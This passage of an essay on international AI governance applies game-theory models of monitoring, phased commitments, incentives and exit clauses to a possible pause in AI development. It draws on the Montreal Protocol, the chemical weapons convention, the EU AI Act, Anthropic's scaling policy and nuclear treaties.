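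This catch-up time, minus any time the leader needs to restart its programme, is the leader's response window. Gan's main example sets the restart time at zero. An inspection system that took ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though neither country had visibly gained on the other.

The next step is to work out how much monitoring would deter cheating. The payoffs have the same form as in the earlier example of two states tempted to race.

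| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does find out in time, it restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6, and the cheating country then gets 1.0 too. If the probability of timely detection is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating is no better than complying once *p* reaches about 32%.

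Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings per month that it would produce while a country was cheating. The chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is

*p* = 1 − e^(−*mw*).

For *p* to reach 32%, *m* times *w* must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, that requires 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. A six-month window requires twice that rate.

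Each country also has to think the monitoring is worth paying for, so an agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each country gains by cooperating. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, so each gains 1.5 by cooperating. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, so 27*m* can be at most 1.5.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Within the gain of 1.5? |
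|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | Yes |
| **6** | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | Yes |
| **12** | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | Yes |
| **18** | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | Yes |
| **24** | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the two countries would rather race than pay for it. Before then, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because both countries will race if each expects the other to cheat.

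### What would lengthen or shorten the pause

If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could keep cooperating until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause would be left for a cheat to catch up. If it cost twice as much, an agreement would be impossible from the start, because the agreement would need a window of nearly 14 months and the follower needs only 12 to catch up.

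The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the example, that reduction raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The follower catches up at the same speed, but both countries have more to lose by cheating and are willing to pay more for monitoring.

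If the leader needed one month to respond to a finding, the last workable date would fall to month 14.8. If it needed two months, the date would fall to month 10.9. An international inspectorate could easily lose two months to argument. Baker reports that, for 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under its most extensive inspection rules had undeclared nuclear activities. Automatic triggers therefore look more valuable, since they would at least remove the argument over whether to inspect.

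Faster growth in compute has a similar effect. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would again end at month 10.9. Gan treats this growth as fixed, but negotiators might be able to change it. Limits on new chips would slow it and lengthen the response window, which is a good reason to combine a pause on research with a limit on hardware.

Closer rivals have less time. A country six months behind the leader, with as much compute, would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

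### How much weight the dates can bear

The dates depend heavily on unmeasured numbers. Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and to control over AI, which are used to calculate the payoffs. Many of the other numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which racing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The payoff table uses lower risks. When Gan substitutes the scenario's risks, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, because before month 6.1 a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to cheating. If the scenario's 75% is changed to 25%, cooperation ends almost immediately because avoiding a race is worth much less.

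The model also depends on Gan's assumption that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In the main example, the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that achievement mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

A 32% chance of detection may deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but it leaves a 68% chance that an attempt would succeed, which many governments would find too high. To cut the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.19 findings a month. That would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains by cooperating. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, so the model leaves out disputes over false alarms.

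Finally, the model leaves out the loss of security from transparency that Coe and Vaynman describe. Even a moderate loss could matter a great deal. Suppose each country lost 0.5 in security by admitting inspectors, whether or not anyone cheated. The most that either would pay for monitoring would fall from 1.5 to 1.0, and cooperation would end just before month six.

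## Negotiated phasing

In negotiated phasing, the parties divide a commitment into agreed steps, each with a date or condition that triggers the next. Finland chose its nuclear waste site this way, with a separate decision at each stage. Most agreements require less at first than the one in Gan's model, where two countries stop on the same day all research that makes AI more capable. Each country in that model can therefore gain the whole prize by cheating from the start.

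Like a phased agreement, a delay puts off the full commitment, but nobody has to do anything in the meantime. Under a moratorium everyone stops at once, often without agreeing on what comes next, as when biologists put off some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, while a phased agreement with fixed dates moves on to its next step if nobody acts. This difference matters because it is usually easier to block a decision than to get one.

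Phasing could help settle a dispute because smaller steps leave less to gain from cheating at any one time. Early steps also provide information about later ones, and people who stand to lose get time to adapt.

### How smaller steps can hold a deal together

Suppose a government would gain 10 by breaking a full commitment, while keeping it brings 2 in every period. The government has a discount factor of 0.8, meaning that it values each period at 80% of the one before. If it cheats, it loses all the benefits from the next period on, which are worth

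2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 8.

Cheating gains more than that, so the deal fails.

If the governments split the commitment into five equal steps, one per period, cheating gains only 2 at a time. This assumes that nobody can undo a completed step, that the benefits grow in proportion to the steps taken, and that a government that cheats still loses all later benefits. The last column of the table drops the assumption that steps are permanent.

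| Step | Benefit per period | Value of future benefits | Gain from cheating if earlier steps are permanent | Gain from cheating if earlier steps can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.4 | 6.3 | 2 | 2 |
| **2** | 0.8 | 7.1 | 2 | 4 |
| **3** | 1.2 | 7.7 | 2 | 6 |
| **4** | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2 | 8 |
| **5** | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2 | 10 |

The deal holds throughout if the steps are permanent. If the government can undo them, it can reverse all five at the end and gain 10, so the deal fails. It would still fail if the steps stopped at four, because benefits would stay at 1.6 a period, making the future benefits worth 6.4, less than the 8 the government would gain by cheating.

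Phasing also delays the benefits of an agreement. If a full commitment from the start could hold, it would be worth 10 to each government, counting the first period. The five-step version is worth about 6.7. Two steps would be enough to prevent cheating in this example and would be worth 9, so adding more steps only causes further delay.

The example doesn't depend much on the assumption that benefits grow in proportion. If none arrived until the fifth step, future benefits would still be worth about 4.1 at the first step, twice what a party would gain by cheating. The example depends more on the gains from cheating being spread evenly across the steps. If cheating at the last step gained a party 9, the deal would fail there, however small the earlier steps were.

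The assumption that a cheat loses all later benefits is much more demanding. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study games in which neither player can ever reduce its cooperation. A country that has scrapped its missiles can't punish its rival by restoring them, so it can only refuse to take further steps. In the five-step example, a government that skipped the last step would still keep its 1.6 a period and lose only the extra 0.4 a period, which is worth 1.6 in total. Skipping the step gains 2, so the government skips it. Its rival expects this, so the fourth step becomes the last one, and the same reasoning then rules out that step and all the earlier ones.

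Lockwood and Thomas show that cooperation can survive under these conditions if there is always another step to come. Suppose each unit of cooperation lowers a country's own payoff by 1 per period and raises its partner's by 2, and the discount factor is again 0.8. In the best outcome their formula allows, the two countries go 37.5% of the way to full cooperation in the first step, and each later step is 62.5% as large as the one before. They reach 61% after two steps and about 90% after five, but never 100%. With a discount factor of 0.5 or less, they would not cooperate at all.

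They also find that a little reversibility helps, which seems to contradict the table. Being able to undo steps makes cheating more tempting, but it also lets the other side punish a cheat more harshly, and in their model the harsher punishment matters more. In the five-step example the punishment is already total, so reversibility only makes cheating more tempting. Both results suggest that negotiators should make the steps hard to undo and the rewards easy to withdraw.

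### Learning and adapting along the way

The case for learning from early steps starts from Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in 1980. The dilemma implies that there is never a good time to regulate a technology. While it is new, people don't know enough about its harms to regulate it well. By the time they do, companies and customers depend on it and resist control.

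Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, thinks the record is better than that. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he points out that a new machine may pollute in ways that scientists already understand. Engineers have also made civil aviation very safe without predicting every failure, by building in several layers of protection. The dilemma is worse when scientists have yet to discover how a technology does harm. CFCs were already in wide use when scientists worked out in the 1970s that they could destroy ozone. Parson also expects trouble with technologies that are hard to define, including AI.

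Parson advises being more willing to adopt controls before the evidence is complete, as long as regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect them later. Phasing is one way to do this. Governments can accept a small first step on weak evidence if they have already agreed when to review the evidence. Parson admits that giving experts more power to change rules raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

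People don't always learn what they need to know from a first step, though. Cutting the use of a chemical by a fifth shows what the substitutes cost, but a small trial of a new technology may reveal little about a danger that appears only on a large scale. A slow schedule can also give the industry time to become too entrenched to control.

Giving people time to adapt can soften opposition and make deeper commitments possible. Governments have cut tariffs gradually even though they can easily restore them. In one explanation that Lockwood and Thomas describe, workers leave the protected industries after the first cuts and may lose their specialised skills. A government then gains less from restoring the tariff than it would have at the start, so it can credibly promise deeper cuts.

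### The Montreal timetable

In 1987, the governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol agreed to limit the use of CFCs in stages, but not to end it. The original text, which the British government published as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (HMSO, 1990), required developed countries to hold their consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998.

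The dates were a compromise. A 1987 draft from UNEP, the UN's environment agency, still listed eight and ten years as possible deadlines for the 50% cut. The final text set the deadline at nine and a half years after the treaty took effect. Governments also let countries count the output of some factories already under construction towards their 1986 production, which suited the Soviet Union.

The 50% cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the governments voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Governments that doubted the science could therefore try to stop the cut if new evidence supported them, but they would have had to persuade many of the others.

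In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC consumption by 2000, as the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records. They also agreed to meet again in 1992 to try to speed up the phase-out. At that meeting, in Copenhagen, they moved the deadline up to 1996 because of what EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer* calls "alarming new discoveries" about the damage to the ozone layer. The table compares the limits for developed countries at the start of each year, as a percentage of 1986 consumption, excluding exemptions.

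| Year | 1987 schedule | 1990 schedule | 1992 schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1994** | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| **1995** | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| **1996** | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| **1997** | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| **1999** | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| **2000** | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The London schedule was stricter overall but looser at first. It dropped the 20% cut due in July 1993, so companies could have kept using CFCs at the 1986 level until the end of 1994. In return, they faced a 50% cut in 1995 and a complete phase-out in 2000. Giving industry more time at the start may have made the tougher later cuts easier to accept, although the Copenhagen schedule soon removed most of that extra time.

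Governments could revise the schedule quickly because they didn't have to ratify the changes. Under the original adjustment procedure, any proposal had to rest on the expert panels' assessments and reach governments six months before the meeting. If governments tried and failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption could adopt the proposal. The decision bound every party six months after the official notice, including any that had voted against it. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) now requires the two-thirds majority to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.

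This procedure covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it, and ratification was much slower than adjustment. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen adjustments took effect for all parties on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting. By July 1993 only 65 parties had ratified the amendment agreed in London three years earlier.

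Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person a year got a ten-year grace period. They had to stay below that level during that period, so they could not become large users before their own cuts began. For CFCs, the ten years ran from the London schedule rather than the faster Copenhagen one, so developing countries had until 2010 to phase them out, 14 years later than developed countries. By then, companies elsewhere had been working without CFCs for years. Developing countries also received money to help them switch.

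Phasing probably helped the Montreal Protocol mostly by letting governments learn and industries adapt, rather than by making cheating less tempting. A country that secretly kept making CFCs would have earned some money but gained no decisive advantage. Favourable conditions may also explain much of the Protocol's success. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, before governments had tightened any limits. But the adjustment procedure let governments turn such news into binding rules within a few years. If every government had needed to ratify the new dates, some would very likely still have been following the 1987 schedule in the mid-1990s.

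Governments later phased out some of the substitutes too. Many companies had replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which also damage the ozone layer, though less. Developing countries had to cut their HCFC use to 32.5% of the 2009–10 average by 2025 and must reach zero in 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment.

### Destroying chemical weapons

Countries that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention with stockpiles had to destroy them in stages after it took effect in April 1997. They had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and 100% within ten. Members could extend the final deadline by up to five years, to April 2012.

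Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States nearly 28,000, and neither destroyed its stockpile by the extended deadline. Russia struggled to pay for its destruction plants and started late. In the United States, people living near the depots in Colorado and Kentucky objected to burning nerve and mustard agents, and Congress made the army look for other methods. By early 2012 the Americans had destroyed about 90% of their stockpile. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than 11 years after the deadline.

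In the five-step example, missing a deadline counts as cheating and ends the deal. The convention survived missed deadlines because other governments could tell whether a country was running late or cheating. International inspectors watched the destruction plants operate and could confirm that the stockpiles were shrinking. In December 2011 the members voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the late countries continue under closer reporting and more visits. Without inspectors in the plants, a ten-year delay would have looked much more like a decision to keep the weapons.

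The steps were also permanent, since destroyed nerve agent can't be recovered. But the largest step came last, so a country could have met every earlier deadline, then stopped and kept 55% of its stockpile. Such a large gain from stopping before the last step can undo a phased deal. It mattered less here because neither government seems to have valued the old weapons much. In 1985, long before the convention existed, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. The case is therefore better evidence that a phased deal can survive missed deadlines than that phasing persuaded anyone to disarm.

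It also covers only the weapons that countries declared. The Salisbury attack in March 2018 came about five months after Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile.

### If-then commitments

If-then commitments tie rules on AI to capabilities rather than dates, because nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do in a given year. If a system reaches a certain capability, its developer must have a certain safeguard in place before going further. For example, if a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, its developer would have to protect it against theft and block dangerous requests before releasing it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds of this kind.

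If-then commitments are attractive because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on what to do if it arrives. Suppose a pause would cost a company $100 million. A director who sees only a 5% chance of reaching the threshold that triggers it expects the promise to cost $5 million, while a more worried colleague gets a safeguard. But if later tests suggest a 90% chance, the expected cost rises to $90 million for both. The commitment is easiest to make when the threshold seems far away, and the pressure to abandon it is greatest just before it applies.

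A precise threshold also reduces the problem Parson sees with hard-to-define technologies, since nobody has to decide what counts as "AI". But whether a model has crossed the threshold is still a judgement, and if the developer makes it, the developer has a financial reason to find that the model hasn't.

Anthropic adopted the first well-known policy of this kind in 2023. It defined levels of safeguards for increasingly capable models and promised to pause training more powerful ones if its safeguards fell behind. In May 2025 it applied the next level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. No government forced the company to do this, and it came at some cost to the company.

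In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

As in the earlier example of two racing states, a promise to hold back is hard to keep unless the rival holds back too. A company with a large lead loses less by pausing, because it may still be ahead when it resumes. Anthropic kept the less burdensome kind of commitment, to add safeguards, and gave up the one that would have hurt it most if its rivals kept going.

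The change also shows that a phased commitment binds weakly when only one party has made it. Nobody had promised Anthropic anything in return, so no partner could withdraw a benefit when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Critics could damage its reputation, but a competitor that had never made the pledge would not face even that penalty. Supporters can fairly reply that a company shouldn't leave a promise in its policy that it no longer expects to honour, and that a safety-minded developer has less influence over the others if it falls behind. But that reply supports getting the other developers to make the same promise.

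The policy change suggests that a joint agreement would need to cover what happens if one developer reaches a threshold well before the rest, though a single case can't show that no company would ever pause alone.

Some steps in such an agreement could also be undone. Unlike destroying nerve agent, stopping a training run is easy to reverse, because the developer can restart it from a saved copy. A developer could delete the model, but it would be hard to prove that no other copy existed, and its engineers would still remember how they built it. Not building a data centre is a more lasting step, because a country that changed its mind would need a long time to catch up. The gain from cheating may also differ greatly between stages. If the last stage of AI development brings most of the military or commercial advantage, small early steps won't make that stage any easier to give up.

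### The EU AI Act's moving dates

European governments phased in most of the EU AI Act by date. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages over the following three years. In July 2026, six days before a large group of these duties were due to apply, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus changed the schedule. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

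| Rule | Original start | Start after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bans on practices such as social scoring** | February 2025 | Already in force |
| **Duties for general-purpose models** | August 2025 | Already in force |
| **Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring** | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| **Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts** | August 2027 | August 2028 |
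| **Bans on AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material** | None | December 2026 |

The original timetable was clearly an example of phasing. Legislators divided the act into steps with fixed dates, starting with the bans and giving companies longer to prepare for the more complicated duties. The postponement is arguably part of the same process. The European Commission, which proposed it, said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were running late, which is the kind of information early steps are supposed to produce. Legislators also tightened the act in places, adding new bans while they moved the older deadlines.

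However, the new law let companies postpone their duties without doing anything extra in the meantime, so that part of it was a delay. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the act did not require an expert assessment and a notice period before dates could change. Companies spent much of 2026 not knowing whether the August deadline would hold. The delay saved money for companies that had waited and left those that had paid to be ready on time with little benefit.

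The objection about notice is stronger than the one about delay itself. The London schedule of 1990 also postponed a cut, but governments made that change three years before the cut was due and agreed to a complete phase-out in exchange. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have been closer to phasing in one respect, because the high-risk duties would have started a set time after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. A trigger like that gives companies a reason to help finish the standards only if they believe the final date is firm. They have some reason to doubt it, because an earlier deadline was moved with six days left.

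## Payments, penalties and exit clauses

Companies that were ready for the EU's original deadline gained little by being ready, so some may wait longer next time. Governments make similar calculations about treaties when they decide whether to join, whether to comply, and whether to stay when circumstances change. Negotiators can influence these decisions with payments, penalties and exit clauses, although a clause that makes one decision easier can make another harder.

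### Why countries join

In the late 1980s, developing countries had good reasons to stay out of the Montreal Protocol. CFCs were cheap, demand for refrigerators was growing, and rich countries had done most of the damage to the ozone layer. A country outside the treaty could also free-ride, benefiting from a thicker ozone layer that others had paid for.

In 1990 governments agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs developing countries face in giving up the chemicals. Every three years, experts estimate how much these countries will need, and governments then agree on a budget. The Fund lists budgets of $160 million for 1991–93 and $540 million for 2021–23. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*.

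The treaty also bans members from trading the chemicals, or products that contain them, with non-members. Brack notes an exception for non-members that can show they meet the treaty's limits. Governments had planned to cover products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, until experts advised that this was unworkable.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the fund and the trade ban gave countries strong incentives to join and comply. The treaty was self-enforcing in the sense that no outside authority had to compel anyone. The ban's effect depends on how many other countries have joined. Suppose ten countries trade these products, each trading partner is worth 1 to a country, and joining costs 3. Without a ban, a country that joins pays 3 and keeps the same nine partners, so it stays out.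 With a ban, members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If seven of the other nine have joined, joining is worth 7 − 3 = 4 and staying out is worth 2. If only five have joined, joining is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and staying out is worth 4. But if a fund covers the whole cost of joining, five other members are enough, because joining is then worth 5 and staying out is still worth 4.

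The ban can't attract the first few members, who need other reasons to join. The threat also has to be credible, and Barrett points out that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. The Montreal ban was credible because imposing it would have benefited members by keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. In Barrett's account, they never had to impose it. Brack reports that the negotiators later disagreed about whether the ban was mainly meant to increase participation or to stop industry from moving, though it could do both.

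India, the usual example, planned to expand its use of CFCs and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and the protocol's fund was offering to pay for the switch away from CFCs. Both incentives applied at once, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

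Many policy experts think the Montreal Protocol worked because DuPont wanted it to. The company's CFC patents had expired, and it hoped to profit from replacements. But Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the US Environmental Protection Agency, remembers the industry opposing the treaty and thinking it had blocked the deal. He says the industry looked seriously at what it could sell instead only after governments signed. If he is right, the treaty partly created the industry support that others credit for its success.

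A ban on selling AI chips to countries outside an agreement might be harder to sustain. Members that make chips would lose sales by enforcing it, and the excluded countries would have more reason to build their own chip factories.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five states that had already tested nuclear weapons can keep them for the time being. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Wasil and colleagues think an AI agreement could similarly attract members by sharing safe applications of the technology.

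The NPT's rewards have three weaknesses. Some civilian nuclear technology also helps a country build a bomb, the promise to disarm has no deadline, and countries can sometimes get the benefits without joining. In 2008, for example, the main exporters of nuclear technology made an exception for India, which has nuclear weapons and has never signed the treaty.

The NPT contains no formal punishments either. Koremenos (2014) contrasts it with the International Coffee Agreements, which set out penalties in detail, and argues that negotiators may leave such provisions out on purpose. Powerful states can punish informally. In the mid-1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea to drop its plan to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for a bomb. South Korea depended on American troops for its defence, so the pressure worked without a clause in the treaty. Informal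 punishment is much less reliable against a country that doesn't depend on anyone.

### Help, penalties and rulings

Members of the Montreal Protocol usually respond to a violation by asking what went wrong. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, a government can report another government or itself, and the Secretariat can also raise a problem it finds in the data. The accused government normally has three months to reply. A committee of ten member governments then looks for an "amicable solution", and all the members decide what to do. Their options, listed in the Secretariat's *Annex V*, escalate from technical and financial help to a formal caution, and then to suspending some of the country's rights under the treaty, including those related to trade and funding.

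Governments do report their own violations. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of implementation committee recommendations* records that in 2025 Israel admitted exceeding its 2024 limit for HCFCs, the chemicals that replaced many CFCs, and said it was preparing a plan to return to compliance. Victor studied the procedure's first six years in *The Early Operation of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* and concluded that the procedure had already contributed significantly to the treaty's effectiveness.

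In 1995, in the first serious test of the Montreal Protocol, Russia said that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. Other members restricted its exports and made international funding depend on better data and a phase-out plan. Foreign donors then helped pay to close the factories. Russia stayed in the treaty and ended production in 2000, nearly five years late.

The procedure is weaker against violations that nobody reports. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere found that emissions of CFC-11, which every country should have stopped making by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. Official reports had shown nothing wrong. The next year the scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell quickly.

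If a WTO member loses a case and doesn't comply with the ruling, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. Barrett gives the example of the tariffs the United States put on imported steel in 2002. The European Union won its case against them, then prepared tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, where President George W. Bush needed votes in 2004. Bush dropped the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to start, but they had already protected American steelmakers for about 20 months.

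The same system failed to settle the dispute over GM crops. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the EU had stopped approving new GM products. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had in effect suspended approvals between 1999 and 2003, which caused undue delay, and that six member states had banned particular products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel didn't decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval. The EU didn't appeal. It later settled with Canada and Argentina, and the United States took steps towards retaliation in 2008 but held off. In 2015 the EU let its members ban the growing of GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as farming policy. More than half of them did so within months, for all or part of their territory.

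In the steel case, the threat to one American industry outweighed the benefit to another. European governments faced voters who did not want GM crops at all, and a ruling about delays and missing paperwork could not change that. The 2015 law did more to ease the dispute inside Europe than the ruling did, because it let each country act on its own values.

These cases bear on a disagreement about treaty compliance. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes take the managerial view that help works better than punishment, while Downs and colleagues take the enforcement view that demanding treaties need penalties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Chayes and Chayes traced most violations to unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or changes that take longer than planned. Sanctions solve none of these problems and are expensive for the countries that impose them.

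Barrett, who also takes the enforcement view, adds that a penalty mustn't depend on the violator's cooperation. Under the Kyoto climate treaty, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country also had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could hold out for a generous one. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it was leaving the treaty.

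Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested naming and shaming in a laboratory game. Players pledged poker chips towards a shared target and reviewed each other's pledges. The reviews led players to promise more, but these players gave barely more than those without reviews. A game can't reproduce years of diplomacy, but the result suggests that pledges are a poor measure of what people will do.

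Each view fits a different kind of violation. Russia lacked the money to close its factories, so paying for the closures helped. The United States could have removed its steel tariffs on any day, so technical advice would have been useless. A government that doesn't want to comply will often claim that it can't. Making help conditional on data and a plan, as in the Russian case, is a sensible way to test that claim. With a limit on AI training, the main parties would nearly always be able to comply, since they would only have to refrain from training beyond the limit. That makes the enforcement view more relevant to AI than it was to CFCs.

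### Why a way out can bring countries in

In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to insurance. A government that can leave if a treaty turns out badly has less to fear from joining, and may accept stricter rules.

Suppose a government has an 80% chance of gaining 3 a year from a ten-year treaty and a 20% chance of losing 15 a year. If it can't leave, the treaty is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 150 = −6 on average, so the government refuses to join. If it can leave on a year's notice and finds out at the start whether the treaty is a bad one, it can lose at most 15, and the average value rises to 24 − 3 = 21. Cutting the notice period to four months raises the value only a little further, to 23.

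The drawback is that the other parties can leave too. Helfer warns that governments will use an easy exit, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Their partners then have less reason to invest in the treaty. In the example, a government that feared its partner might leave suddenly could easily value eight more months of warning at more than the 2 it would gain from a shorter notice period.

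*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examines how states balance these concerns. Helfer reports that 60% of the 142 treaties in the paper's random sample had an exit clause. Treaties whose members would be tempted to break them tended to have longer notice periods. Treaties meant to bind future governments tended to have longer waiting periods, during which no member can leave. So the findings support including an exit clause, but not making exit as easy as possible.

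Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, used data on 619 environmental agreements, mostly for 2004 to 2014, to study which treaties states sign. They found that states were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal, though few agreements had them. States also preferred the kinds of exit clause they had accepted before, perhaps because the same officials advise on successive treaties. States may have signed some of these agreements for other reasons, but the finding on notice periods is hard to reconcile with the idea that an easier exit always attracts more members.

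Withdrawal from treaties is uncommon but not extremely rare. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 across 5,416 multilateral treaties, only 191 of which had ever lost a member.

Waiting and notice periods can protect a treaty from one government's change of mind, but not from a disagreement that returns every few elections. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement didn't allow any country to leave until late 2020. The withdrawal took effect the day after the presidential election he lost, and his successor brought the country back within four months. Trump withdrew again after returning to office.

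### Iran, the INF Treaty and New START

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and accept close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. Negotiators tied the relief to Iran's compliance in stages. Iran first removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. Most of the relief came in January 2016, after inspectors had confirmed both actions.

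The deal also included an unusual penalty called snapback. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to do so, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

But the penalty was designed for cheating by Iran, and the United States left the deal first. The Trump administration withdrew in May 2018. According to Wasil and colleagues, it argued that the deal was too weak on enrichment and ignored Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. Inspectors had found Iran in compliance. European governments wanted to continue, but large European companies left Iran because they feared American penalties. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium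 to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with IAEA inspectors. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions. Only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China called this legally void. In October, Iran said it no longer considered itself bound by the 2015 nuclear deal. In November, the IAEA said it still could not verify what had happened to Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which it had last estimated at about 440 kg.

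Snapback worked as its drafters intended, but it could not make Russia and China enforce the sanctions. The deal also shows a risk of making rewards easy to withdraw. The side providing them can punish cheating, but it can also withdraw them from a partner that has kept its word. Iran had no comparable penalty to use against the United States and could only resume the work it had promised to limit.

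The INF Treaty also failed to resolve a dispute over compliance. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of breaches of its own. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and meetings of its joint commission changed nothing. In February 2019 the United States gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended that August.

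Leaving was the strongest response the treaty provided for, but it helped Russia, the violator, in one way, because Russia no longer had to deny building the banned missiles. The United States had other reasons to leave, including China, which had never joined and had a large force of missiles in the banned range. A smaller penalty, such as a right to match each illegal missile while keeping the remaining limits, might have preserved part of the deal, though probably not if the United States mainly wanted to be free to respond to China.

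New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without either country having withdrawn. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but no binding agreement replaced the treaty before it expired. Because the treaty ended automatically, keeping any limits required a new agreement at a time when the two governments could not agree to resume inspections.

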